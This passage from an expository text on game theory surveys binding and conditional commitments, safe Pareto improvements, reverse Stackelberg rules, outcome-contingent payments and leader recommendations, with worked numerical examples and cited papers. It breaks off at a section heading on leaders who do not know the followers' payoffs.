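Agreeing on a continuation profile only affects what the players expect, and everyone stays free to do something else. A binding commitment changes what its maker can do, so a player can commit to an action that would not be an equilibrium of the original subgame. In the sequential duopoly, suppose that Bob can irrevocably rule out Left after Up before Ann moves. This makes his threat credible. Ann then gets 0 from Up and 1 from Down, so she chooses Down, and Bob gets 3 instead of 1.

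This is consistent with subgame perfection, because ruling out Left is itself a move in a larger game. The players first choose their commitments, and each combination leaves a different restricted version of the original game. Subgame perfection in the larger game requires that the players be in equilibrium in every restricted version and that no player could gain by committing differently. For example, if Susan alone bound herself to work hard on her joint project with Roberto, he would not work hard, and she would get 5 instead of 6. She would therefore not commit alone, although both would get 7 if both committed.

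### Ruling out some of one's own actions

*Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) studies two players who each choose a number between 0 and 1, such as an output or a tax rate. Before choosing, both simultaneously limit themselves to an interval. They then see each other's intervals, and each picks a number from their own. The model assumes that each player has a single best reply to any number the other picks, and that the player's payoff falls as their own number moves away from that reply in either direction.

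Every Nash equilibrium of the original game survives, since both players can commit to their equilibrium actions. The players can also reproduce the outcome of a leader-follower game if one commits to a single number and the other keeps every option open. There are usually many other outcomes as well. For example, take two firms without costs, where a firm that produces *x* while its rival produces *y* earns

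*x*(1 − *x* − *y*).

Without commitment, each firm produces 1/3 and earns about 0.11. If Ann's firm leads, it produces 1/2 and earns 0.125, while Bob's produces 1/4 and earns 0.0625. Suppose instead that Ann limits herself to exactly 0.4 and Bob limits himself to outputs of at least 0.3, his best reply to 0.4. Ann earns 0.12 and Bob 0.09. Ann would like to commit to more if Bob would cut his output in response, but his floor prevents that, so raising her output to 0.45 would reduce her profit to 0.1125. If she committed to less than 0.4, he would produce more, and her profit would also fall. Bob's floor thus protects him from a leader who would otherwise produce more. With similar floors, any output for Ann between 1/3 and 1/2 can be an equilibrium, so a game with one equilibrium now has infinitely many.

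Bade and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. One player commits to a single action, and the other sets either a floor or a ceiling at their own best reply to it. At least one player must be choosing a best reply, because otherwise both would be stuck at a limit of their interval, short of their best reply. One of them could then commit to a single action slightly closer to their own best reply. The other, still stuck at a limit, would not react, so the player who changed would gain.

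This also explains why the outcomes are almost always inefficient. Since Bob is at his best reply, cutting his output from 0.3 to 0.29 would lower his profit by only 0.0001 and raise Ann's by 0.004. If she also cut hers by 0.01, both would be better off. But they cannot sustain such cuts through separate commitments, and Bade and colleagues showed that extra rounds of commitment add no new outcomes. Bade and colleagues also applied the model to tax treaties that bind each of two countries to a range of rates. In their example, every outcome the treaty adds is better for both countries than their original equilibrium, but none is efficient.

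Because these commitments are free, they can also preserve a bad equilibrium. In Aumann's game, both players could commit to *d* and get 7 each instead of 9. Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, showed that a small cost of committing leaves the efficient equilibrium as the only outcome in pure coordination games and in stag hunts, a class of games like Aumann's. In their model, players can rule out actions over several rounds, pass, or give up the right to commit.

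Suppose that ruling out an action in Aumann's game reduces a player's payoff by 0.1. Both players committing to *d* is no longer an equilibrium, because if one commits, the other would choose *d* anyway and can avoid the reduction by not committing. Both players ruling out nothing and then playing *d* isn't an equilibrium either, because either player could rule out *d*, which would lead the other to choose *c*, and get 8.9 instead of 7. In the remaining equilibrium, both play *c* without ruling anything out.

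The argument resembles Ben-Porath and Dekel's about burning money, where having the option was also enough. Their result fails when both players can burn money at once, whereas Dutta and Ishii's allows simultaneous commitments. Dutta and Ishii's result assumes that players do not randomise over their commitments, and in other kinds of games the same power to commit does not necessarily make outcomes more efficient.

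### Committing one decision at a time

Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2015), in *Sequential Commitment Games*, asked whether a mediator who knows only the game tree, and not the players' payoffs, could ensure an efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for every player. Before play, the mediator goes through the decision nodes in a fixed order and asks the player who moves at each node whether they want to commit to an action there. Everyone hears the answers, and the mediator enforces any commitments.

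The four-move centipede game shows how this can help. Under backward induction, Ann stops at once, so she gets 2 and Bob gets 1. Suppose the mediator starts with Bob's decision at move 4 and works back to Ann's at move 1.

- If Bob commits to stopping at move 4, Ann commits to stopping at move 3. Bob then lets play pass move 2, because otherwise Ann would stop at move 1 and leave him with 1. They get 4 and 3.
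- If Bob commits to continuing at move 4, nobody wants to stop earlier, and they get 6 and 5.

Bob therefore commits to continuing. He gives up the 6 he could have taken at move 4, but he gets 5 instead of 3.

The theorem covers every two-player game with perfect information in which neither player is indifferent between different outcomes. If the mediator asks about each decision immediately after asking about all the decisions that could follow it in the game, there is a single equilibrium outcome, and it is efficient. The published version, *Sequential commitment games* (2017), states the same result.

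The order is important. In another of their examples, Ann moves first and Bob responds after seeing her choice.

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Left** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Ann: Right** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the mediator asks Ann first, she commits to Right and they get 2 each, although both would prefer 3 each. If she waited, Bob would commit to playing Left whichever move she made, and she could get no more than 1. In the order that the theorem requires, Bob makes this commitment, so Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 4. That outcome is efficient, but Ann would have got 2 if neither player had been able to commit.

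The proof is by induction on the size of the tree. When the mediator asks about a decision, everything below it is already settled, so each action leads to a known outcome. Suppose Ann makes the opening move, which the mediator asks about last, and the final result is worse for both players than some outcome *c* in the first branch the mediator asked about. If the commitments in that branch had led to *c* instead, Ann could have chosen *c* at the end, so she would have got at least what *c* gives her.

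Bob would also do at least as well as *c*. Since Ann originally got less than *c* gives her, Bob must have been able to steer the remaining commitments to a point where she had nothing as good as *c*. At that point she would now choose *c*, so he can secure *c* or something he likes better. The players in the first branch therefore passed over a result better for both, which the theorem for smaller games rules out because that branch is a smaller game.

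With more players, somebody else may do the steering. In a four-player example, player 1 can go left, where player 3 decides whether everyone gets 3 or everyone gets 1. If player 1 goes right, player 2 chooses who decides next:

- Player 4 can choose payoffs of (4, 4, −3, 4) or 0 for everyone.
- Player 3 can choose payoffs of (2, 5, −2, −2) or −1 for everyone.

Player 3 commits first, at the left-hand decision, and chooses 1 for everyone. This lets player 3 deter player 4 from committing to the outcome with the −3, by threatening to commit to (2, 5, −2, −2), which they both dislike. The threat works because player 1 will go right for a payoff of 2 when the left is worth only 1. If player 3 had chosen 3 for everyone, the threat would be useless, and player 4 would get the 4. Instead, player 4 backs down and everyone gets 1.

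Arieli and colleagues also constructed a larger four-player tree for which no order works for all payoffs, and they left the three-player case open. In games like the centipede, where each decision but the last is only whether to stop or continue, working back from the end gives an efficient outcome for any number of players.

Even with two players, the mediator's choice of who commits first may determine who gains. Suppose that Ann chooses between two branches. In one, she then decides between payoffs of (1, 2) and (0, 0), with her own listed first. In the other, Bob decides between (2, 1) and (0, 0). Whoever commits first can commit to (0, 0) in the branch they control, so that play goes to the other branch and they get 2.

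### Commitments that depend on other commitments

A shop that promises to match any competitor's price makes a conditional commitment. Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids this problem by letting each player's commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action.

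Their example is a divorce in which each side can hire a lawyer, but the same idea works for Susan and Roberto. Suppose each can send an agent to do the project, and a flexible agent works hard only if the other agent is flexible too. If both send flexible agents, they get 7 each. If Susan does the work herself instead, Roberto's agent will not work hard, and she gets at most 6. Sending flexible agents is therefore an equilibrium, and it makes cooperation possible in a game they play only once. But if tough agents, who never work hard, are also available, both players sending tough agents is an equilibrium as well. Neither player can get more than 6 against a tough agent. The first equilibrium is more plausible, since sending a flexible agent is never worse than the alternatives.

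The general result is much less selective. The lowest payoff to which the other player can hold player *i* is

*w*ᵢ = min over the other's strategies of [ max over *i*'s strategies of *u*ᵢ ],

where both players may randomise. Kalai and colleagues proved that for any finite two-player game there is a set of voluntary conditional commitments under which every feasible payoff pair that gives each player at least *w*ᵢ is an equilibrium outcome. A pair is feasible if some lottery over the outcomes of the original game produces it on average.

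Their proof constructs the commitments. Each player submits a contract, which specifies a lottery over outcomes, together with a number between 0 and 1 and a fallback action. If both submit the same contract, the fractional part of the sum of their numbers determines the outcome. If the contracts differ or either player declines to commit, both take their fallback actions.

In equilibrium, both players submit the same contract, pick their numbers uniformly at random and draw their fallback actions from the mixture that holds the other player to *w*. Neither can bias the lottery, because the fractional part of the sum is uniformly random whichever number one player picks. A player who submits a different contract faces the other's fallback action and gets at most *w*.

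In the battle of the sexes, *w* is ¾ for each player. Contracts for Bach, for Stravinsky, for a coin toss between them and for many wasteful lotteries are all equilibria. If Ann submits the contract for Bach and Bob the one for Stravinsky, their fallback actions give each of them ¾ on average. They still have to coordinate, now on a contract rather than a concert, and they disagree for the same reason as before.

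Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this. They compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale takes effect only if both sign the same one. They think the two would probably agree on a contract if they could talk first. That is reasonable when a sale at almost any price benefits both, but if each holds out for a better contract, talking may only reveal the disagreement.

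### A protocol that forces the players towards efficiency

Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, proposed that a planner could narrow the possibilities by designing the negotiation, even without knowing the game's payoffs. In each of up to *K* rounds, the players announce strategies one after another and then vote in turn on the combination. If everyone accepts, the combination becomes binding. After *K* failed rounds, they play the original game without commitments.

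In games with perfect information and no ties, this always leads to an efficient outcome if *K* is large enough, for any number of players. Let *v*ᵢ(*K*) be player *i*'s equilibrium payoff with *K* rounds. Any player can reject the first proposal and move to a negotiation with one round fewer, so

*v*ᵢ(*K*) ≥ *v*ᵢ(*K* − 1) for every player *i*.

If the outcome with *K* − 1 rounds is inefficient, some combination of strategies would be better for everyone. Suppose all but the last player have announced their parts of it. The last player can complete it, and everyone will accept. The last player would propose something else only if it is even better for that player and the others would still accept it. Since there are no ties, everyone gains strictly. The same reasoning applies to the player before, and to each earlier player in turn. An extra round therefore raises everyone's payoff until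 the outcome is efficient. Because the game has finitely many outcomes, the increases must stop, and one round more than the number of outcomes is enough.

Arieli and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply to Xiong's protocol, because the players in their model commit to single actions and have no veto. When there are ties, Xiong's protocol ensures only that at least one equilibrium is efficient.

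Extending the protocol to simultaneous moves, where subgames most often have several equilibria, requires a harsher rule. If the players never agree, the planner imposes a penalty on all of them that is worse than any outcome of the game, so everyone accepts any proposal in the last round. In the battle of the sexes, if Ann announces first, she announces Bach and Bob can only follow. The protocol thus leaves a single outcome, but which one depends on the order of announcements. Bob may do worse than without the protocol, so he has little reason to agree to it.

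### Improving on a game without predicting it

People usually judge a contract by what they would get without it. If a game has several equilibria, they may disagree about what they would get, and each may sincerely expect the equilibrium they like best. In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed looking for commitments that avoid this disagreement, called safe Pareto improvements. These change the game so that everyone is at least as well off, and sometimes better off, however the original game would have been played.

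*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which each player wants to dare while the other swerves. In this version, one of the players, Bob, can also concede.

| | Bob: Dare | Bob: Swerve | Bob: Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Ann: Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

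Bob would never concede voluntarily, because swerving is better for him whatever Ann does. The pure equilibria are the two outcomes in which one player dares and the other swerves. If each player expects to be the one who dares, each expects a payoff of 5. The two payoffs never total more than 8, so no contract can guarantee each player 5, even if one pays the other.

They can still agree to play a token game. Each secretly writes "Dare" or "Swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The words have no effect by themselves, but Ann and Bob have bound themselves to act on them as follows:

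| Ann's paper | Bob's paper | What they must then do | New payoffs | Payoffs in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | Dare | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 | −9, −9 |
| Dare | Swerve | Ann dares, Bob concedes, Ann pays Bob 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Swerve | Dare | Ann dares, Bob concedes, Ann pays Bob 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Swerve | Swerve | Ann dares, Bob concedes, Ann pays Bob 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |

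In every row, each player gets at least as much as in the original game, so Ann and Bob can both accept the arrangement even if each expects to win.

The arrangement deliberately keeps a small chance of the disaster. If both players could write "Dare" and get a compromise, they would have more reason to write it, and the token game would no longer resemble the original. Each original payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5, which leaves the players' incentives unchanged. In the mixed equilibrium, for example, each player dares with probability 1/6 in both games.

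The guarantee depends on two assumptions about play. One is that removing an action that is always worse than another, such as Concede, does not change how people play the rest of the game. The other is that people play two games in the same way if each player's payoffs in one are

*u*′ᵢ = *m*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, with *m*ᵢ > 0,

where *u*ᵢ is that player's payoff from the corresponding outcome of the other.

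The second assumption is natural when the payoffs fully describe what the players want, but it may fail when they are sums of money. In McKelvey and Palfrey's centipede experiment, for example, more games ended at the first move when the stakes were higher. Forward induction is less of a problem, because players would sign this agreement whichever outcome they expected, so no one can infer from their signing which action they plan to take.

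The commitment also has to be enforceable. Sauerberg and Oesterheld emphasise in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) that outsiders can check afterwards whether the players did what the token outcome required, so a court or a concern for reputation could enforce the commitment. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original scheme, players send representatives with altered goals, and an outsider would have to verify how the representatives make their decisions.

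### When no safe improvement exists

The 2025 paper concludes that a two-player game has no safe improvement of this kind, without payments, if play might lead to two or more different efficient payoff pairs. If the original game might end in an efficient outcome, the payoffs from that outcome must stay the same in the token game. Because the new payoffs are a straight-line function of the old ones, leaving two different values unchanged leaves every value unchanged.

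A single efficient outcome can also prevent a player from gaining. Without payments, the outcome (1, 5) in the Chicken example is efficient, so Ann's payoff of 1 has to stay fixed. She has other payoffs above and below 1, and any straight line through that point other than the original one would lower some of them, so only Bob could gain from a token game. Payments avoid this problem because conceding gives a total of 8, which is more than any outcome the players might otherwise reach. If Bob could not concede, payments between him and Ann would not help, because every outcome except the crash would already give the best total of 6.

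The 2026 paper considers bringing in an outsider in such cases. Suppose Bob cannot concede, and the players agree that if both write "Dare" they will swerve instead and pay a total of 24, split equally, to the holder of a security. This leaves each with −9, as if they had crashed. They sell the security in advance and share the price. A buyer who expects each of them to write "Dare" with probability 1/6 would pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67. At that price, the players' average total rises from 5⅓ to the maximum of 6.

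This works for almost any game in which play might be wasteful, but the buyer is making an ordinary bet and so needs to estimate probabilities. The buyer, who also profits if both players dare, must have no way of influencing them. If the players could make other commitments before the sale, they might promise to act recklessly in order to raise the price.

Even if a safe improvement exists, finding it can be hard. For token games with lotteries, a computer can quickly determine whether there is one, but if players can only rule out some of their own actions, the problem is NP-hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, study someone who must choose which of several games other people will play. Determining whether one game is safely better than another can be just as hard when the list of assumptions about how play in the games is related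 is arbitrary. But with natural assumptions like the two above, a fast procedure that combines them step by step finds every safe improvement that follows from them.

### Choosing among safe improvements

The players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the version of Chicken where Bob can concede, another token game would add 2 to all of Ann's payoffs and leave Bob's unchanged, and a third would add 2 to all of Bob's and leave Ann's unchanged. Both are safe, since no total exceeds 8, but Ann prefers the first and Bob the second. If they cannot agree, they play the original game. In the 2026 paper's simulations with random games, payments made safe improvements more common and more valuable, but they also tended to make agreement harder, because the players could divide the gains in more ways.

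*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial answer for players who act through computer programs that can read each other's code. In the paper's example, two people let AI assistants arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, no meeting happens and both people get 0. Each person may tell their assistant to insist on their favourite slot because they expect the other assistant to give way.

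Each program could instead renegotiate, starting by working out what both programs would have done by default. If that outcome is inefficient and both programs name the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they keep to their defaults. In the example, both could name the third slot as the replacement for any failure to agree.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players need not fear losing bargaining power by being willing to renegotiate, if they are sure that nobody will treat a program worse merely for that willingness. Under similar assumptions, each player does at least as well by being willing to accept the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. Here this payoff is 1 for each person, which the third slot provides. In the battle of the sexes, it is also the payoff that Rabin's result guarantees after enough rounds of talk.

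Players can secure this minimum without first agreeing on a particular improvement, but DiGiovanni and colleagues also proved that their argument cannot guarantee more. If the players' interests conflict, they may hold beliefs under which they never do better than this minimum, even with repeated renegotiation.

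## Response rules, payments and signals announced by a leader

Renegotiation requires both players to agree, but a leader who can bind herself doesn't need the follower's consent. Besides committing to a single action or a mixture of actions, she can announce how she will respond to whatever the follower does, promise payments that depend on the outcome, or privately advise several followers what to do.

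### Announcing a response

Ann and Bob play this prisoner's dilemma, with Ann as the leader.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ann commits to a single action, Bob defects whichever she picks, so she does best to defect and gets 1. Mixing the two actions doesn't help, because Bob still defects. But if she will see Bob's action before she takes her own, and can commit in advance to a response to each of his actions, she has four rules to choose from.

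| Ann's rule | Bob gets by cooperating | Bob gets by defecting | Ann gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate exactly if Bob does | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Do the opposite of what Bob does | 0 | 5 | 0 |

If Ann announces "I cooperate exactly if you do", she gets 3. Such games are called reverse or inverse Stackelberg games. The leader announces a function α from the follower's actions to her own, the follower chooses an action *b*, and the leader plays α(*b*). *Incentive Design and Utility Learning via Energy Disaggregation* (Ratliff, Dong and colleagues, 2013) describes a utility company that announces a reward for each level of electricity use and lets the household choose its level.

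There is a limit to what a rule can achieve. Averboukh (2014), in *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers*, proved that the leader can reach a pair of actions (*a*, *b*) exactly when

*u*_F(*a*, *b*) ≥ max over *b*′ of [ min over *a*′ of *u*_F(*a*′, *b*′) ],

where *u*_F is the follower's payoff. The right-hand side is what the follower can guarantee himself if the leader always responds as harshly as possible. No rule can push him below it, since he can choose the action whose worst result is best. If the pair does give him at least this much, the leader can announce that she will play *a* if he plays *b*, and otherwise whatever hurts him most. No other action then gives him more than *b* does.

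Bob can guarantee himself 1 by defecting, so Ann cannot get her favourite outcome, in which she defects, he cooperates and he gets 0. The best outcome she can get is mutual cooperation, unless her rule can include a lottery. In that case, she can take most of the gain for herself by promising to cooperate with a probability just above 1/3 if Bob cooperates, and to defect if he defects. Bob then gets slightly more than 1 by cooperating, and Ann gets almost 4.33.

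All this works only if Ann's announcement is binding. If she announces "I cooperate exactly if you do" but is free to break her word, she will defect whatever Bob does. Once Bob has cooperated, she gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so keeping her promise would mean giving up 2. If Bob has defected, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Bob foresees this and defects, and they get 1 each.

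Punishments can also need to be binding. In an example of Averboukh's, the leader chooses a number *x* and the follower a number *y*, both between −1 and 1. The leader gets *x* − *y* and the follower gets *x* + *y*. If the leader commits to a fixed number, the follower chooses 1, and she gets at most 0. Suppose she announces instead that she will choose 1 if he chooses −1, and −1 otherwise. She gets 2 if he complies. But he gets 0 whether he complies or chooses 1, and if he chooses 1, she has to carry out a punishment that leaves her with −2. She can break this tie by asking for −0.99 instead of −1. He then gets 0.01 if he complies and at most 0 otherwise, and his compliance gives her 1.99.

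A follower who aims for −0.99 and lands on −0.98 gets the full punishment, which makes such a rule dangerous when actions are imprecise or hard to observe. An affine rule is gentler because the leader's action changes linearly with the follower's. Worku, Tsegaw and Kassa (2022), in *Static multilevel reverse Stackelberg games*, give conditions under which an affine rule is enough. In the simplest case, the leader's action must matter to the follower at the target, and the outcomes the follower likes at least as much as the target must form a convex set that curves away from the line touching it there. The leader can then choose a line that touches this set only at the target, so the rule offers the follower nothing else he likes as much.

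Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, use a model that we can read as two people sharing a job. Suppose the job has size 8, the leader does *u* and the follower does *v*. With one choice of the model's parameter, their costs are

leader: (8 − *u* − *v*)² + 2*u*² + 2*v*²,

follower: (8 − *u* − *v*)² + *v*².

The leader would like each of them to do 2, which gives her a cost of 32. If she commits to doing 2, the follower does 3 and her cost is 35. The best fixed amount, about 2.2, lowers her cost only to 34.9. If she instead announces the rule *u* = 3 − *v*/2, the follower's best choice is 2 and her cost is 32. For each extra unit he does, she does half a unit less, so he has no reason to do more than she wants. Under this rule, a small mistake by the follower changes her response only slightly.

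### Paying for a reply

The leader can also leave her own action fixed and pay the follower to choose the reply she wants. Suppose she plays *a* and promises to pay *P* if he plays *b*. He is willing to do so if *u*_F(*a*, *b*) + *P* is at least *u*_F(*a*, *b*′) for every other reply *b*′. The smallest payment that achieves this is the price of the reply:

*P*(*a*, *b*) = max over *b*′ of *u*_F(*a*, *b*′) − *u*_F(*a*, *b*).

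To get the follower to play *b*, the leader must pay him the difference between his payoff from his best reply and his payoff from *b*, which is zero if *b* is already a best reply. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) points out that a leader who commits to a single action can find her best offer by subtracting this payment from her own payoff in each cell of the payoff table and picking the cell with the highest result.

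In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann must pay Bob 2 to get him to cooperate if she cooperates, and 1 if she defects. This leaves her with 3 − 2 = 1 in the first case and 5 − 1 = 4 in the second, so she commits to defecting and pays Bob 1 to cooperate. Bob ends up with 1, the same as if both defected.

At this price Bob is indifferent. If Ann pays 1.01, only 0.01 more, he strictly prefers to cooperate. As in the ultimatum game, she has an optimal offer only if he accepts when he is indifferent, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that he does.

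Sometimes a leader needs to commit to both a strategy and a payment. In an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, the leader chooses the column and the follower chooses the row. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Leader: Top | Leader: Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower: Left** | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Follower: Middle** | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| **Follower: Right** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays Bottom, the follower plays Middle, and the leader gets 0. The leader can get more only if the follower plays Left. Suppose she commits to playing Top with probability *p*. The follower then gets 0 from Left, 2 − 4*p* from Middle and 1 − *p* from Right. To induce the follower to play Left, the leader must pay the larger of the last two amounts. Her payoff from Left before this payment is 2 − 3*p*.

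- If *p* is below 1/3, Middle is the follower's best alternative, and the leader keeps (2 − 3*p*) − (2 − 4*p*) = *p*.
- If *p* is above 1/3, Right is the best alternative, and she keeps (2 − 3*p*) − (1 − *p*) = 1 − 2*p*.

Her payoff rises until *p* reaches 1/3 and falls after that, so she can get at most 1/3. At *p* = 1/3 she must pay 2/3 on average. She can do this by promising to pay 1 if the outcome is Bottom and Left, because she plays Bottom two times in three.

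Neither commitment is enough by itself. Without payments, the follower prefers Right to Left unless the leader always plays Top, which gives her −1. Suppose instead that she can promise payments but can't commit to a strategy. If she always plays Bottom, she must pay the follower at least 2 to make Left as good as Middle, which leaves her with nothing. She would sometimes play Top only if it were one of her best choices, and then she gets −1. If she can make both commitments, playing Top occasionally makes Middle less attractive, and the payment offsets the follower's preference for Right.

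Payments also do not make up for being unable to randomise. In Matching Pennies, a leader who must commit to one side of the coin gets −1. She could pay the follower to let her win, but she would have to pay 2 to win 1, which again leaves her with −1.

### Several followers and the leader's favourite equilibrium

When a leader's promises leave several followers with more than one equilibrium, Sauerberg and Oesterheld make the optimistic assumption that the followers play the one best for the leader. Averboukh assumes the same for response rules. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that, even under this assumption, finding the leader's best commitment is NP-hard with only two followers and a leader who has a single action. In the games used for the proof, payments do not help the leader, and the difficulty lies in finding the followers' equilibrium that is best for her.

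The assumption can make payments look unnecessary. Suppose that Carol runs the Bach concert and earns 2 if Ann and Bob both come, and nothing otherwise. Ann and Bob both choosing Bach is already an equilibrium, so under the optimistic convention Carol should pay nothing and expect 2. If they go to Stravinsky instead, she gets nothing. A bonus of 0.5 for choosing Bach would not persuade either of them to switch alone, because Ann would lose 1 by doing so and Bob would lose 3. Removing the Stravinsky equilibrium requires a different payment scheme.

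The problem changes if the followers also commit. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider three players who, one after another, each announce an action and payments to the others. The first player can promise the third an enormous sum for punishing the second if the second departs from the plan. The second player then complies, so the first never has to pay. A computer can find the first player's best commitment quickly if the players commit to single actions, but the problem is NP-hard again if they can commit to mixtures.

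### Private recommendations

A leader can also coordinate several followers by telling each of them privately what to do. In *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011), the leader commits to a probability *p*(*s*) for every combination *s* of everyone's actions. She draws one combination, tells each follower only their own part of it, and plays her own part. Unlike in a correlated equilibrium, where the mediator must give every player a reason to follow the draw, the leader here is bound to follow it.

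The leader chooses the probabilities that maximise

Σ *p*(*s*) *u*_L(*s*),

subject to an obedience condition for each follower *i*, each recommendation *s*ᵢ and each alternative *t*ᵢ:

Σ *p*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) [ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the other players might do. The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1.

The unknown probabilities appear only in weighted sums, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. A follower who receives the recommendation *s*ᵢ judges it by the probabilities of the others' actions given that recommendation, which are *p*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) divided by the total probability of *s*ᵢ. Multiplying the condition by that total removes the division. If the followers had to randomise independently, as in a Nash equilibrium, each *p*(*s*) would be a product of separate unknown probabilities,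 and the problem would no longer be linear.

If one adds obedience conditions for the leader, the program finds her best correlated equilibrium. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) points out that, because adding conditions can never raise a maximum, this proves Von Stengel and Zamir's result that commitment is at least as good for the leader as any correlated equilibrium. With a single follower, recommendations add nothing to an ordinary commitment, because a leader who sometimes recommends one action and sometimes another can do at least as well by always recommending the one that gives her more on average.

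Conitzer and Korzhyk show what recommendations can add with two followers, a lion and a wildlife photographer. The leader manages a wildlife refuge.

- The manager goes to one of two open places, A or B. She gets 2 if she meets the lion, 1 if the lion is at the other open place, and 0 if it is hiding.
- The lion goes to A, B or a hiding place. It gets 1 if it meets nobody and 0 otherwise.
- The photographer goes to A or B, or stays at home. She gets 2 if she meets the lion, 1 if she stays at home, and 0 if she goes out and misses it.

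Suppose first that the manager cannot send recommendations. If she randomises between A and B, the lion risks meeting her in either place, so it hides and she gets 0. If she commits to A, the lion can safely go to B as long as the photographer stays at home. But the photographer stays at home only if the lion is at B no more than half the time, so the manager gets at most ½.

When the manager can make recommendations, she tosses a coin to choose her own place, sends the lion to the other one and tells the photographer to stay at home. The lion therefore meets nobody. The photographer doesn't know where the lion is, so going out would give her a payoff of 2 half the time, which is no better than staying at home. The manager gets 1 for certain, but she would then like to join the lion, so the plan works only because she is bound to it.

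Obedience is not the only equilibrium here. If the lion always hides, it also gets 1, the photographer still stays at home, and nobody can gain by changing alone, but the manager gets 0. This equilibrium depends on a tie, so a small reward to each follower for obeying would remove it. Carol's case has no such tie. If she privately recommends Bach to Ann and Bob, both can obey, but both can also ignore her and go to Stravinsky, and neither would want to switch alone. The linear program includes the conditions for obedience to be an equilibrium, but it does not rule out other equilibria.

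If followers obey, recommendations also make payments easy to calculate. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's obedience conditions include a payment for following each recommendation, and the problem remains a linear program for any number of followers. The leader needs no independent mediator, but her followers must believe that she draws recommendations as announced. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) suggests that a leader could earn this trust by building a reputation for sending signals and acting on them with particular probabilities.

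When there are several leaders, each must also be willing to stay committed. In *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2019), leaders can opt out one after another and become followers. A public plan specifies how to draw recommendations after every possible sequence of departures, much as a continuation profile specifies an equilibrium for every subgame. There is always a plan that gives no leader a reason to leave at any stage, because it can use the same correlated equilibrium no matter who has left. But there may be no plan that also gives the remaining leaders an efficient result after every departure.

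### Specifying what follows every promise

In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026), an equilibrium specifies how play continues after every possible combination of promises, and each promise must be optimal given those continuations. The model does not assume that play after a promise will suit the player who made it, or that a player who is indifferent between promises chooses the one the other player prefers. It does assume favourable tie-breaking later, when the players choose what to say and do.

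One of Geffner's examples can be read as a sale. A product is equally likely to be sound or defective. A shopkeeper knows which it is and advises a customer whether to buy it. Each pair of payoffs lists the shopkeeper's first.

| | Customer buys | Customer does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Product is sound** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Product is defective** | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |

The shopkeeper always wants a sale, so the customer learns nothing from the advice. Buying gives the customer 2 on average and not buying gives 1, so the customer always buys. The shopkeeper gets 4, and the total is 6.

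Suppose instead that both make binding promises at the same time, before the shopkeeper learns the product's condition. In one equilibrium, the shopkeeper promises to burn 5 if the customer buys a defective product, and the customer promises to burn 12 in the same case. The shopkeeper would then lose by selling a defective product and so gives honest advice. The customer buys only sound products, so neither burns anything. They get 2 and 3 on average, and the total falls to 5.

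The shopkeeper would like to return to the original outcome, but in the continuation after any other promise from the shopkeeper, the customer ignores the advice. Because of the customer's promise, buying without advice would give the customer −4 on average, so the customer doesn't buy and the shopkeeper gets 0. Persuading the customer to buy would take an average payment of 5, which is more than the sale is worth. If the customer withdraws the promise to burn 12, the customer again ignores the advice and gets 2 instead of 3.

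How far such continuations can lower the total depends on who can make promises and in what order. Geffner's results imply that the total in this game is never below 6 if the shopkeeper promises first or is the only one who can make promises. If the customer promises first, there is always an efficient equilibrium, but the total can be as low as 2. If only the customer can make promises, the customer can guarantee no more than the original 2, because ignoring the advice is a possible continuation after any promise.

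### When the leader does not know the followers' payoffs

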